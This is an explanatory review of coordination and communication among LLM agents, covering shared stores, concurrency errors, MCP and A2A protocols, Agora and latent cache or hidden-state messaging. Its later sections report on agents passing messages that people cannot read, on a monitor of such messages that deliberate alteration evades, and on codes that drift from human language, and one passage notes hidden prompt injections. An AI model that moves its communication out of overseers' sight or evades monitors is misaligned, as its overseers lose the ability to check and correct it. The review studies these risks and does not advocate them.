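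ALFWorld scores can depend heavily on small details of the setup. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model received records of past attempts as examples. Standardising the actions in 19 of the records' 877 lines raised its success rate from 20.1 to 82.1 percent, a larger difference than the one between PatchBoard and LangGraph. A much smaller model trained for such tasks reached 95.7 percent in *GraphHCA* (2026), so PatchBoard's score isn't especially high for this environment.

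Comparisons with modified versions of the system are more informative. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions without PatchBoard's full set of checks, one with a plain blackboard and one with a structured JSON blackboard. Both solved fewer tasks than PatchBoard, and the plain one cost much more per success. So a shared store alone does not explain the result, even with structured entries.

Removing PatchBoard's schema and restricted edit format more than doubled the tokens used per success and sharply lowered the success rate. Removing the limits on what each worker could see lowered the success rate by a similar amount, while removing other parts did less harm. PatchBoard did best with the tightest limit tested, 1,000 characters. Much of the improvement may therefore come from giving workers less to read.

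The checks themselves use few tokens. In the example run, schema fragments, editing instructions and similar overhead took about 600 of 40,300 tokens, and the Architect took another 2,800.

### Malformed entries and false entries

Zhang and colleagues also inserted 200 faults of each type. The first four rows show the share of faults that got into the store, so lower is better. The last row shows how often the system stopped workers that were repeating themselves, so higher is better.

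| Fault | Plain blackboard | JSON blackboard | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Wrong field or type | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Edit without permission | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| False claim | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Repetition stopped | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The zeros are expected from a correct kernel, which is designed to reject these edits. The JSON blackboard, by comparison, kept out most malformed entries but let in about half of the unauthorised ones. Structure helps enforce the format of entries, but a system must also check who may write where.

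PatchBoard still accepted 43 percent of the false claims, though that was fewer than the blackboards accepted. Its verifier may explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. In a separate test on 240 HotpotQA questions, PatchBoard, Flock and LangGraph were about equally accurate, and Flock made the fewest unsupported claims. Zhang and colleagues warn users not to treat a valid entry as a correct one.

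### When two agents edit one field

An edit can also be true when an agent prepares it and wrong by the time it reaches the store. Suppose two migration agents share a field that counts the tables left to move:

| Step | What happens | Value in the store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A reads 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Agent B reads 12 | 12 |
| 3 | A moves a table and writes 11 | 11 |
| 4 | B moves another table and writes 11 | 11 |

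The correct value is 10. B relied on a stale read, meaning a value that had changed since B read it, and its write erased A's change, which is called a lost update. Both agents had permission, and 11 is a valid number. PatchBoard lets a worker guard against this by adding a test to its edit:

```
[
  { "op": "test",    "path": "/tables_left", "value": 12 },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/tables_left", "value": 11 }
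]
```

With this test, the kernel rejects B's edit because the field no longer contains 12. B can then read the field again and write 10. But a worker that leaves out the test doesn't get this protection. PatchBoard's published algorithm waits for one worker to finish before calling the next, so its results are little evidence about agents that work simultaneously.

Updates are easily lost when agents write to the same entry. In *S-Bus* (2026), four agents did this in a store that kept only the last write, and the store silently lost data in all 20 trials. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a developer's report of the same kind of problem, in which contributions from parallel agents were missing from the final state.

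Giving agents separate fields prevents lost updates but not stale reads. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded a case on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. A faulty release had left three services on a bad version. Agent A listed the services to find which ones needed repair. Agent B then read the version of one of them, geo, and created a trial copy with that version. Two seconds later, A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the bad version and would have received users' traffic at the next release.

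Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided this. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had gone first, A would have found the copy and repaired it. Simultaneous runs are called serialisable if their combined result is the same as running them one at a time in some order.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) proposes checking, when an agent edits a file, that the files it relied on haven't changed. A similar check here would have passed B's edit, because geo was still on the version B had read. It could have stopped A only if it counted the list of services as something A had read.

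Databases have two standard ways to guarantee a serialisable result. One locks everything a program reads or changes until the program finishes. The other lets programs run freely, checks for conflicts at the end and restarts any program that used out-of-date information. Both suit database operations that take milliseconds, but an agent may work for minutes or hours and read far more than it needs. On ten tasks designed to cause conflicts, locking was only 1.04 times as fast as running one agent at a time and caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Restarting was slower than running one agent at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Agents with no coordination succeeded in 13 percent of trials.

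Lyu and colleagues' system instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. If edits took effect in the wrong order, ordinary software undoes and reapplies them. The system was 1.4 times as fast as running one agent at a time, and its success rate was within 5 percent of that method's. However, the guarantee again depends on a language model's judgement, and an inexpensive model misjudged a change's relevance in 5 percent of trials.

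### Additions, retractions and the CALM theorem

Some work needs no such coordination. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, explain a theorem about which programs can run on several machines and get consistent results without waiting to learn what the others know. The theorem depends on whether a program is monotonic, which means that more information never makes it withdraw a conclusion:

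```
P is monotonic if, for all sets of inputs S and T:
S ⊆ T   implies   P(S) ⊆ P(T)
```

The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") states that a program can be implemented consistently without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Hellerstein conjectured this in 2010, and Ameloot and colleagues later proved it.

Suppose three agents check Priya's backup and the third finds a fault, but its report arrives late. One program announces any fault it finds, and another announces that there are no faults:

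| Reports received | Program that looks for faults | Program that looks for no faults |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes | Announces nothing | Announces "no faults" |
| Two passes and one failure | Announces "fault found" | Must withdraw "no faults" |

The first program is monotonic, so it can raise the alarm at the first bad report. The second can't safely announce anything until all the reports have arrived, and confirming that they have requires coordination.

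Sometimes a developer can turn the second kind of question into the first. If the planner names the three required checks in advance, a program can wait until all three have passed and then announce it. No later report can make that announcement false. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a similar method for online shopping, where the checkout message lists every earlier change to the basket and each server processes those changes before the checkout.

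Retractions are harder to handle. Agents can record a retraction as another entry instead of deleting the original, and their copies of the store will eventually match, regardless of the order in which entries arrive. But before relying on a claim, an agent must check that nobody has retracted it, and a retraction may not have arrived yet. Replacing a field's value causes a similar problem, because the result depends on which write arrives last. PatchBoard avoids this by sending every edit through one kernel, which is itself a form of coordination.

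*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) applies the theorem to a travel-planning experiment by Ou, Vaduguru and Fried. The LLM agents in that experiment could add entries to a shared notebook but not change existing ones. Meiklejohn argues that such agents can work without coordination and still reach a consistent answer. The theorem supports this for the notebook's contents but not for what the agents conclude from them, because a language model may withdraw a conclusion after reading a new entry, or reach a different one if the same entries appear in another order.

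The distinction is still useful for deciding where to coordinate. In *CoAct*, agents share their discoveries freely but synchronise before taking actions that change a shared environment. The migration agents could likewise add notes about each table at any time and coordinate only before changing billing.

### Undoing completed steps

Another approach is to act first and undo the work if a later step fails. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the saga, a database method from 1987 that pairs each step with a compensating step. Its example is a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel there and a flight home.

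```
All bookings succeed:     T1  T2  T3  T4  T5
Fourth booking fails:     T1  T2  T3  (T4 fails)  C3  C2  C1
```

`T` is a booking and `C` cancels it. If the hotel in Cologne is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order, and then revises the plan. It doesn't have to lock anything while the agents work, but the airline may charge a cancellation fee, and another agent may already have acted on the flight booking. Some steps also have no reliable compensation. If the migration agent overwrites billing, the compensating step is to restore the backup, which recovers nothing if the backup is empty.

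SagaLLM also keeps a permanent log of completed actions and has separate agents check plans against the constraints. In one test, friends were travelling to a wedding when a traffic accident tripled journey times. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had a driver set off for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. A log that agents can't rewrite would expose this mistake.

The evaluation is weak evidence that the full system works better. In March 2025, Chang and Geng compared four models with SagaLLM on four planning problems, and reported individual plans but no success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also call OpenAI o1's plan feasible.

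### A board with exact fields and a prose body

Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, check much less. Their board, built for the company Corvic, stores tasks that can remain there for days. Software uses a few exact fields to deliver notifications and assign agents, while only people and language models read the rest. Here is a shortened version of how Priya's migration might appear:

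```
topic:     database migration
status:    waiting
assigned:  migrator
content:   The customer table has moved. I'm waiting for the backup
           check to finish. If it passes, move billing by Friday
           18:00 UTC. If it fails, ask Priya what to do.
```

After writing this, the migration agent registers to watch the task and stops running. When someone posts to the task, the software starts the agent again. A language model called the Board Keeper posts updates about events outside the board. When the backup check finishes, the Board Keeper reads the waiting tasks, decides which ones the result concerns and posts it to them.

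Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that two agents can claim the same task on their board and that any agent can change any status. An agent updates a task by replacing all of it, so if two agents update the same task at once, one update is lost without warning. The agents are given written instructions for avoiding such problems, but the board doesn't enforce them. Hunt and colleagues suggest that the board could at least check that a task's assignment hasn't changed before accepting a new assignment, as PatchBoard's `test` operation does.

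They ran three small simulations with one language model. In the first, an agent waiting for a job through the board used about 920 tokens, whether the job took ten minutes or a day. An agent that checked every 15 minutes and kept its full history used about 152,000 tokens over a day. But an ordinary script that called the agent when the job finished used only about 205 tokens, fewer than the board.

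The second simulation tested whether a language model can replace an exact trigger. Of 250 events that concerned a waiting task, the Board Keeper missed nine, while a program that matched keywords missed 132. The Board Keeper never woke the wrong task, even though every board included a similar job as a decoy. However, each of its misses would leave an agent waiting indefinitely, and the boards were easy, with at most seven waiting tasks.

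The third simulation tested the notes that agents leave for themselves. An agent moved 10, 50 or 200 database tables, started a long job and stopped. On resuming, it had to answer four questions about its progress. The table shows how many of 20 runs got all four right:

| What the agent could read | 10 tables | 50 tables | 200 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its full history | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| A note with contents of its own choice | 20 | 15 | 1 |
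| A note that had to include four listed facts | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In 17 of the 19 failures after 200 tables, the only missing fact was the number of tables already moved, which the agent had not written down. A list of required facts fixed this without a schema, and the agent could still write in prose. Like a schema, the list works only if somebody knows in advance which facts the reader will need.

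Hunt and colleagues also examined 16 tasks that agents on a live board had delegated to other agents. Three failed, including one whose worker stopped at its first call to the model, but the board listed all three as "done". Ordinary software, not a language model, set the status to "done" whenever a worker stopped, even when the worker's exit status showed that it had failed.

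## Can protocols combine natural language with agreed structure?

Like the Agent Board, two protocols for LLM agents mix exact fields with free prose. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects it to other agents. Both specify the message format in detail but leave much of the content to whoever writes it.

### Calling a tool

Anthropic released MCP in late 2024. Before that, as Georgio and colleagues explain, developers had to build a separate connector for each combination of agent and tool. Connecting ten agents to twenty tools could take 200 connectors. With a common protocol it takes 30 implementations, one for each agent and one for each tool.

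According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server offers tools that a language model can choose to call. Each tool has a unique name and a description of its schema. For example, a database server might offer a tool called `move_table` that requires the name of a table. An ordinary program can then reject a call that omits the table's name.

The answer can be less structured than the request. In a weather example from the Model Context Protocol (2025) documentation, the agent sends a record with a `location` field and gets back text reporting 72°F and partly cloudy skies. A language model can read this easily, but a program would have to extract the temperature from the text. Servers can also return structured results. Since the July 2026 revision, these can be any JSON value, and a tool's output schema can use the full vocabulary of JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing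 the structure of JSON data (Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026)).

The same revision removed sessions, so a server no longer keeps track of an agent from one call to the next. If the server needs to connect two calls, it issues a handle, such as `migration-17`, and the agent includes this as an ordinary argument in the next call. Removing sessions makes servers easier to run on many machines, but a language model usually has to copy the handle correctly. The server can reject `migration-71` if no such migration exists, but it can't detect the mistake if the agent has two migrations under way and gives the wrong handle.

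### Delegating to another agent

Google launched A2A in April 2025, and its first stable version followed in March 2026. More than 150 organisations support it, according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers. Ghumare reduces the protocol to four kinds of object:

| Object | Parts with an agreed form | Parts that can be prose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | Addresses, protocol versions, login requirements | Descriptions of the agent and its skills |
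| Task | Identifier and state | The message attached to a state |
| Message | Identifier, sender's role, list of parts | Any text part |
| Artifact (a task's output) | Identifier, list of parts | Its description and any text part |

An agent publishes its card at a fixed path on its website, so a planner that knows the site's address can find the card. A program can compare protocol versions and login requirements, but working out whether "moves databases between cloud providers" covers Priya's job requires reading the skill's description. Ghumare compares the sample requests on a card to product copy, because other agents use them to decide whether to send the agent work.

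Suppose that the migration agent now belongs to an outside contractor. The planner could send the handoff as both prose and a record in one A2A message:

```
{
  "messageId": "handoff-1",
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "parts": [
    { "text": "Priya owns the database migration; finish by Friday 18:00 UTC; do not touch the billing table until the backup is verified." },
    { "mediaType": "application/json",
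      "data": {
        "task": "database_migration",
        "owner": "priya",
        "deadline": "2026-12-11T18:00:00Z",
        "restrictions": [
          { "table": "billing",
            "deny": "write",
            "until": "backup_verified" }
        ]
      } }
  ]
}
```

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* requires each message to have an identifier, a role and some content. The `data` field can contain any JSON value, so the core protocol would also accept a deadline of "soon". The message would still be valid if the planner wrote "Friday" in the text and a conflicting date, 18 December, in the record. It has no field to indicate which part the contractor should follow.

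The label `ROLE_USER` could also mislead. It means the message goes from the client to the server, and here the client is another agent, so the label is not evidence that a person wrote or approved the handoff.

A2A messages have no performative, but the state of a task does some of the same work. An agent that refuses a job marks it as rejected, for example. Priya's migration might go through these states:

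| State | What is happening |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The contractor's agent has acknowledged the task |
| Working | It is moving the customer table |
| Input required | It asks, in prose, whether "do not touch" covers reading |
| Working | The planner has answered |
| Completed | It reports that every table has moved |

An ordinary program can follow these changes without interpreting the conversation. It can also enforce some rules, such as requiring the contractor's software to reject further messages about a completed task, so the planner can't amend a finished job. But A2A has no state for waiting until a backup check finishes, so the contractor's agent would have to choose "working" or "input required" and explain the real reason in prose. The contractor's software could also set "completed" wrongly, as the Agent Board's did.

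The rules are written in prose, which leaves room for confusion. One passage of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the operation that sends a message to return immediately, while another makes it wait, by default, until the task ends or needs input. Ghumare treats waiting as the default and writes that this surprises almost everyone building their first client.

Developers who want stricter messages can define an extension, which an agent lists on its card by web address. If the agent marks the extension as required, it must reject clients that don't support it. Migration companies could use an extension to standardize the fields for restrictions, but somebody would still have to write it and persuade the others to adopt it.

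### Agora: agents that write their own protocols

In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) propose leaving that work to the agents. They argue that no single format can handle every kind of message, cost little to run and be easy to adopt. Prose is flexible and needs little programming, but every message requires a call to a language model. A fixed interface is cheap to run, but programmers have to implement it. In their system, Agora, agents choose between the two according to how often an exchange happens.

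They demonstrate it with two agents. Alice, which runs on Llama 3 405B, manages bookings for guided tours of London and warns customers about heavy rain. Bob, which runs on GPT-4o, provides weather forecasts.

1. Alice asks for a forecast in prose. Bob's model looks it up and replies in prose that the day will be rainy, at 11 degrees, with 12 mm of rain.
2. After a number of such requests, the model calls become the main cost. Alice checks whether Bob already supports a suitable protocol and finds none.
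3. The agents negotiate one. Alice will send a location and a date. Bob will return the temperature in Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four conditions: sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy.
4. A plain-text protocol document records the agreement. Each agent's model then writes ordinary code to handle its side.
5. From then on, the code exchanges short records, and neither agent needs its model for a forecast. If the code fails, the agents can go back to prose.

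Each message includes places to download the protocol document and a hash of it, which is a short code calculated from its text. Changing one character of the document would change the hash, so two agents can confirm that they have the same version without a central registry. Other agents can also reuse the document. If Bob goes offline, Alice can use it with another weather service.

Two agents can still interpret the same text differently. If the document doesn't specify a time zone, Alice's code might request Friday in London while Bob's returns Friday in California. Neither agent detects an error, so neither goes back to prose. Bob also can't report fog, which he could have mentioned in a sentence, because the list of conditions has no value for it.

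Negotiating the protocol and writing the code cost 0.043 dollars, compared with an average of 0.020 dollars for one exchange in prose. The agreement therefore paid for itself by the third exchange, leaving aside the small cost of running the code.

Marro and colleagues also tested a network of 100 agents, in which 85 assistants sent requests to 15 services such as hotels and taxis. Handling 1,000 requests cost $36.23 when the agents communicated in prose and $7.67 when they used Agora. Some assistants sent far more requests than others, which favours Agora because it saves money when requests are repeated. The agents could also share protocol documents through three databases, so most didn't need to negotiate everything themselves.

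In one example, a restaurant's agent asked a delivery service for a driver, and the delivery service checked the traffic with a third agent. No agent knew the whole chain. Marro and colleagues present this as an emergent protocol, but they had already connected the agents by hand and told them which address belonged to which service. The agents only had to work out how to phrase their requests and what information to include.

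The main comparison measures cost and gives no accuracy figures for either network. Code that replaces a model could make fewer mistakes because it handles every request the same way, or it could repeat one mistake across many requests. The fivefold saving is hard to judge without knowing which happened.

A2A's extensions could carry agreements like Agora's, but A2A identifies an extension by a web address instead of a hash, so the extension's owner could edit the document without changing the address. Agents that had read different versions might then act as if they were following the same rules.

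### Prose between agents, structure inside them

*Use of Natural Language for Agent Communication*, a February 2026 proposal by Verma, Bertino and colleagues, reverses Agora's approach by suggesting that agents keep sending prose even when an exchange is routine. Each agent would store information in any structure and use a language model to translate between that structure and prose. The proposal builds on the Natural Language Interaction Protocol, a standard from Ecma International. It was an Internet-Draft, a working document for the body that sets internet standards, and it expired in August 2026.

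Verma and colleagues give the example of a registrar that keeps a directory of agents. An agent introduces itself with a sentence giving its host name and port 1430, and the registrar's model turns this into a web address. Later, the registrar's developers replace the address with three separate fields for host, port and protocol. Verma and colleagues argue that this change would not affect the agents, whereas a fixed message format would force every agent to change.

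But the sentence leaves out one of the three values, the protocol, so the registrar's model must fill in a likely value, request the correct one or leave the field empty. If it fills in `http` and the agent accepts only `https`, the entry will look complete but other agents may be unable to connect. Translation can't supply information that is missing from the message. With a fixed format, a program would at least report that the protocol was missing.

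Ordinary code can also rearrange fields, so developers don't always need natural-language messages to handle a protocol upgrade. An A2A agent can offer versions 0.3 and 1.0 side by side. But this takes work, and Verma and colleagues are right that fixed formats are fragile. Ghumare writes that almost every A2A guide from 2025, including his own, now has the field details wrong. If a client doesn't state its version, agents treat it as using 0.3.

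Verma and colleagues compare their idea to `htons` and `ntohs`, two functions that convert numbers between a network's byte order and a computer's own. The comparison makes the purpose clear but leaves out the main risk, which is that a language model may translate the same sentence differently each time, while those functions are exact and always give the same result.

In their safeguard, the registrar describes its stored record back to the agent, which compares the description with its own information. If the registrar has stored port 1340 instead of 1430, the agent should notice. This works only if the registrar's model writes the description from the record alone. If it can still see the original sentence, it may copy 1430 from there and hide the error. Even a correct description won't reveal that the two sides mean different things by a word such as "verified".

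The draft reports that the prose protocol added little or no overhead and often outperformed traditional registration, but it gives no figures. That would be surprising, since calling a language model normally takes much longer than reading a record. The security section is a single sentence stating that the document should not affect the security of the internet. But an attacker can hide instructions in the prose a registrar reads. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites an assessment that found 506 such attempts in 72 hours on one social platform for AI agents. A simple program that accepts only a number in the port field isn't exposed to this kind of attack.

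Verma and colleagues still want a standard that lists the facts a registration must contain, such as the host, port, owner and certificate provider, but leaves the wording free. This is similar to the list of four required facts that made agents' notes reliable in Hunt and colleagues' simulation. Such a standard would also have exposed the missing protocol, but only if the list had included it.

### Adding classical structure to prose

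A message can also stay in prose and carry a performative. A2A already has a free `metadata` field where a developer could put one:

```
{
  "messageId": "plan-2",
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "parts": [
    { "text": "Say the backup is verified by noon, then billing can move at one." }
  ],
  "metadata": { "act": "propose" }
}
```

The receiving software could refuse to copy any proposal into its record of established facts, so an agent that checked the backup's status there in the afternoon would not find this sentence. The two companies would first have to agree on the labels, because `act` isn't part of A2A. A language model would usually choose the label, and it could mark a guess as `inform`. That might do more harm than having no label, because the software would accept the guess automatically.

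Commitments would fill a different gap. "Submitted" means that the contractor's agent has acknowledged the task, and "working" means that it has started, but neither status commits it to finishing by Friday. A separate `agree` message with the deadline and conditions would give both companies a record to check later. Reid and colleagues also suggest enforcing promises through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Such a program could withhold payment until the billing table arrives, but it could check the quality of the backup only if somebody gave it a test to run.

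Formal checking of conversations deals with the order of messages. If the planner waits for the migration to finish before it requests the backup check, while the migration agent waits for that check before it moves billing, neither will ever finish. A program can find this deadlock in a written pattern of messages before any model runs, and Bollig, Függer and Nowak designed a language for this purpose. The messages can contain prose, because the program checks only who sends what type of message and when. It therefore can't verify whether a report of a successful backup is true.

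*LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization* (2025) proposes a more complete set of rules, with three layers covering the meaning of messages, the integrity of complex transactions, and security. In Priya's migration, the transaction layer would matter if the contractor's agent stopped after moving half the tables. The paper models LACP on telecommunications and argues that incompatible agent protocols are repeating the "protocol wars" of early networking.

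Fragmentation has since decreased somewhat. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation a year later. LACP's layer for meaning addresses a problem that these mergers don't solve, but the paper is an argument for a standard and doesn't establish that its layers would work.

### The same field with different meanings

The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, prepared *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* for the Australian government in August 2026. In it, Reid and colleagues describe what happens when organisations use the same terms but interpret them differently, which they call semantic divergence. They note that a schema doesn't prevent this, because two agents can both accept a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" and still act on different meanings. Priya's company and its contractor might differ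 like this:

| Field | Priya's company | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| `deadline` | Every table must have moved | Work must have started |
| `authorised` | Priya has approved the change | The request came with a valid login |
| `backup_verified` | Somebody has restored the backup and checked the data | The checksums match |

Suppose the planner logs in correctly and asks the contractor to prepare the billing table. The contractor's agent sets `authorised` to true because the login is valid, and `backup_verified` to true because the checksums match. Both values fit the schema, so the agent starts changing billing, although Priya has approved nothing and the backup may be empty. As with the "high-risk" cases, the failure produces no error message.

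The same disagreement could happen within one company, but it is harder to find and fix between two. A2A is designed to hide an agent's tools, memory and plans, so the planner can't inspect how the contractor's agent decides that something is authorised. Priya's company also can't undo a data transfer without the contractor's cooperation. Reid and colleagues add that a hostile agent could exploit the difference in definitions. For example, an attacker with a stolen login would meet the contractor's definition of "authorised" but not Priya's.

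They recommend that the organisations define important terms in their agreement and decide in advance whose interpretation prevails in a dispute. The platform that connects the agents can enforce a common schema, although they acknowledge that this does not settle what the contents of the fields mean. They also recommend testing the agents together before deployment. A test with an empty backup and matching checksums would expose the disagreement in the last row, but only if someone thought to include that case.

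A shared list of definitions is a small ontology, with the same difficulty that classical designers faced in getting people to agree. Two companies working on one migration need only a few terms, however, and they can avoid some of the harder ones by sending evidence in place of a verdict. In this version, the field `backup_verified` is gone:

```
"backup": {
  "checksums_match":  true,
  "restore_tested":   false,
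  "rows_in_billing":  0
}
```

The companies must still agree on what counts as a restore test. But an ordinary program can now stop the migration because the backup contains no billing rows, even if the contractor's agent would have called the backup verified.

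## Can people still read what agents tell one another?

Priya can check whether a backup contains any billing rows because she receives the number in a named field. In latent communication, one model passes its internal numerical states directly to another without turning them into words or fields, so she would have nothing to read.

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which its layers revise in turn. Each layer also calculates a "key" and a "value" for every token. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to draw information from them. It saves the keys and values in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token.

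An agent can send its hidden states or cache to another agent. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a token carries about 15 bits and a hidden state about 40,000. But the receiver may not be able to use most of that capacity.

### Combining two caches

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, had one small model help another answer multiple-choice questions:

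1. Both models read the question, and each builds its own cache. The helper writes nothing.
2. Software matches the two models' tokens, because they may split words differently. It also pairs up their layers, starting from the last.
3. For each pair of layers, a small trained network called a fuser combines the two caches and adds the result to the receiver's cache. A trained gate turns this off for layers where it doesn't help.
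4. The receiver uses the altered cache to write its answer in ordinary text.

Only the fuser needs training, and the two models stay as they were. These are average scores on four tests for a receiver with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards:

| Setup | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after further training | 41.5% |
| Helper sends a written analysis | 42.6% |
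| Cache-to-Cache, with a copy of the receiver as helper | 46.4% |
| Cache-to-Cache, with a different model as helper | 48.0% |

Cache-to-Cache beat written messages by 5.4 points here, and by 3.1 and 4.2 points with two other helpers. But most of the improvement also appeared when the helper was a copy of the receiver and so had no additional information. Using a different model as the helper added only 1.5 points more. The comparison with text is also somewhat uneven, because the fuser had been trained on 500,000 examples and the models exchanging text had no such training.

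The gain in speed is clearer. On one test, Cache-to-Cache took 0.45 seconds per question, while an exchange in text took 1.6 seconds, including 1.3 seconds for the helper to write about 80 tokens.

### Sending hidden states

Du and colleagues' system, Interlat, sends hidden states from the last layer. One agent writes a plan, and the software collects the hidden state for each word. A trained adapter converts these states so that the second agent can take them in as if they were words. The second agent then acts on the plan in ALFWorld, the simulated household used to test PatchBoard.

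With a 7-billion-parameter model, the second agent completed 70.5 percent of tasks of familiar types when it received hidden states, 64.3 percent when it received the plan as text, and 62.1 percent when it received no message. The differences were smaller on unfamiliar types of task (65.4, 62.4 and 62.2 percent). On competition mathematics, Interlat scored 36.9 percent, slightly below the 38.4 percent scored by a model trained on complete written plans.

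The reported 24-fold speed-up comes from shortening the message to eight hidden states, which cut the time to produce it from 9.19 to 0.39 seconds. Training the sender to write such short messages reduced this to 0.20 seconds. Even after this training, the second agent completed 60.5 percent of unfamiliar tasks, no better than with no message.

### Who can use these methods?

Cache-to-Cache requires both models to have read the same text, which rarely suits agents with different jobs. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) introduces an adapter that sends a summary of what the receiver hasn't seen. In early experiments it was 8.5 times as fast as text, and a version for text both models have read took up 13 megabytes, against 956 for Cache-to-Cache. Two other systems avoid translating between unrelated models. LatentMAS, from *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025),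 places the sender's whole cache in front of the receiver's. *KVComm* (2025) sends only the cache from selected layers.

| System | What it sends | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache | Cache | Both models' caches and a fuser trained for that pair |
| Interlat | Last-layer hidden states | The sender's hidden states and a receiver trained to use them |
| Latent Cache Flow | Compressed cache | Both models' caches and a trained adapter |
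| LatentMAS | Whole cache | Copies of the same model, but no training |
| KVComm | Cache from some layers | Copies of one model, or versions fine-tuned from it |

All five need access to the inside of a model. A company that uses a closed model through an API normally gets only the model's output, so it can't use any of the five, although the model's developer could.

### Does the receiver use the message?

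A higher score doesn't prove that the receiver learned anything from the sender. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this by giving the receiver a cache made for a different question. If the content matters, the wrong cache should lower the score.

In one task, the sender saw four invented facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the receiver had to answer a question about one of them. In two others, the receiver could probably find the answer alone. These are the results for LatentMAS running an 8-billion-parameter model:

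| Cache received | Invented facts | School mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| For this question | 100% | 93.7% | 75.2% |
| For another question | 11% | 93.7% | 74.8% |

LatentMAS can clearly carry facts, but when the receiver didn't need any facts, a cache about an unrelated problem worked as well as the right one. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered the medical score by 14.7 points, so the receiver benefited from having a normal cache, whatever it was about. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) reports that latent messages raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on *MATH-500*, a set of competition problems, by 15 points, and that 8.3 of those points remained when the message came from another problem.

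The other systems transferred less. With KVComm, the receiver correctly answered 32 percent of the questions about invented facts when given the right cache and 23 percent when given the wrong one. With Cache-to-Cache, it scored 23 percent either way, close to chance for four options. The test was hard for Cache-to-Cache because the two models had read different things, but the result fits the finding that a copy of the receiver helped nearly as much as another model.

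When Cheng and colleagues pasted the invented facts into the receiver's prompt as text, the receiver also scored 100 percent, so text was enough to deliver these facts. The researchers don't treat this as a fair comparison with written messages, because no agent had to write one.

When agents communicate without text, people can't follow the exchange. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists readability to bystanders among the benefits of a shared language. Du and colleagues accept that latent messages make debugging and monitoring harder. If the planner sent its cache to the migration agent and the billing table was damaged, Priya could save the numbers but couldn't read them to check whether they included the ban. Saving a second or two on a migration that takes hours wouldn't justify losing that check. The case for latent messages is stronger when agents exchange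 thousands of short messages and mistakes do little harm.

### Reading the numbers

People can recover some of the content with another trained model. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a small reader model for caches sent between two copies of Qwen3-4B. The sender has some private facts, sends a cache and makes a public statement. The reader answers 16 preset multiple-choice questions about the cache. If its answers disagree too much with the public statement, it raises an alarm.

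It read 99.5 percent of the facts correctly. When the researchers swapped in a cache with one fact changed, it caught 93.1 percent of the swaps and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of honest messages. With a stricter threshold, it caught 83.9 percent of the swaps and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of honest messages.

Those rates could still leave a person with a lot to check. Suppose 10 of 10,000 messages contain a swapped fact. At the first threshold, the reader would flag about nine of those 10, along with roughly 500 honest messages. At the second, it would flag about eight, and roughly 100 honest ones.

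The reader also can't give a general account of what a message contains. It was trained on artificial messages and answers only the kinds of questions someone prepared, so it might confirm that a cache mentions billing but miss an instruction nobody thought to ask about. It was much less reliable when the researchers deliberately altered messages to evade it.

### When agents invent their own codes

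Agents that exchange words may still become hard to understand, as researchers found well before LLM agents existed. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents to negotiate and found that their language diverged from human language when both agents kept learning from each other. The same year, Kottur, Moura and colleagues showed in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* that agents rewarded for solving a task together could invent effective codes that people couldn't easily interpret.

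Developers now train many language models by rewarding correct final answers. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that this puts no limit on how far a model's written reasoning can drift from human language. In their setup, the average reward depends on:

```
π(y | x)  =  Σ_z  π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)
```

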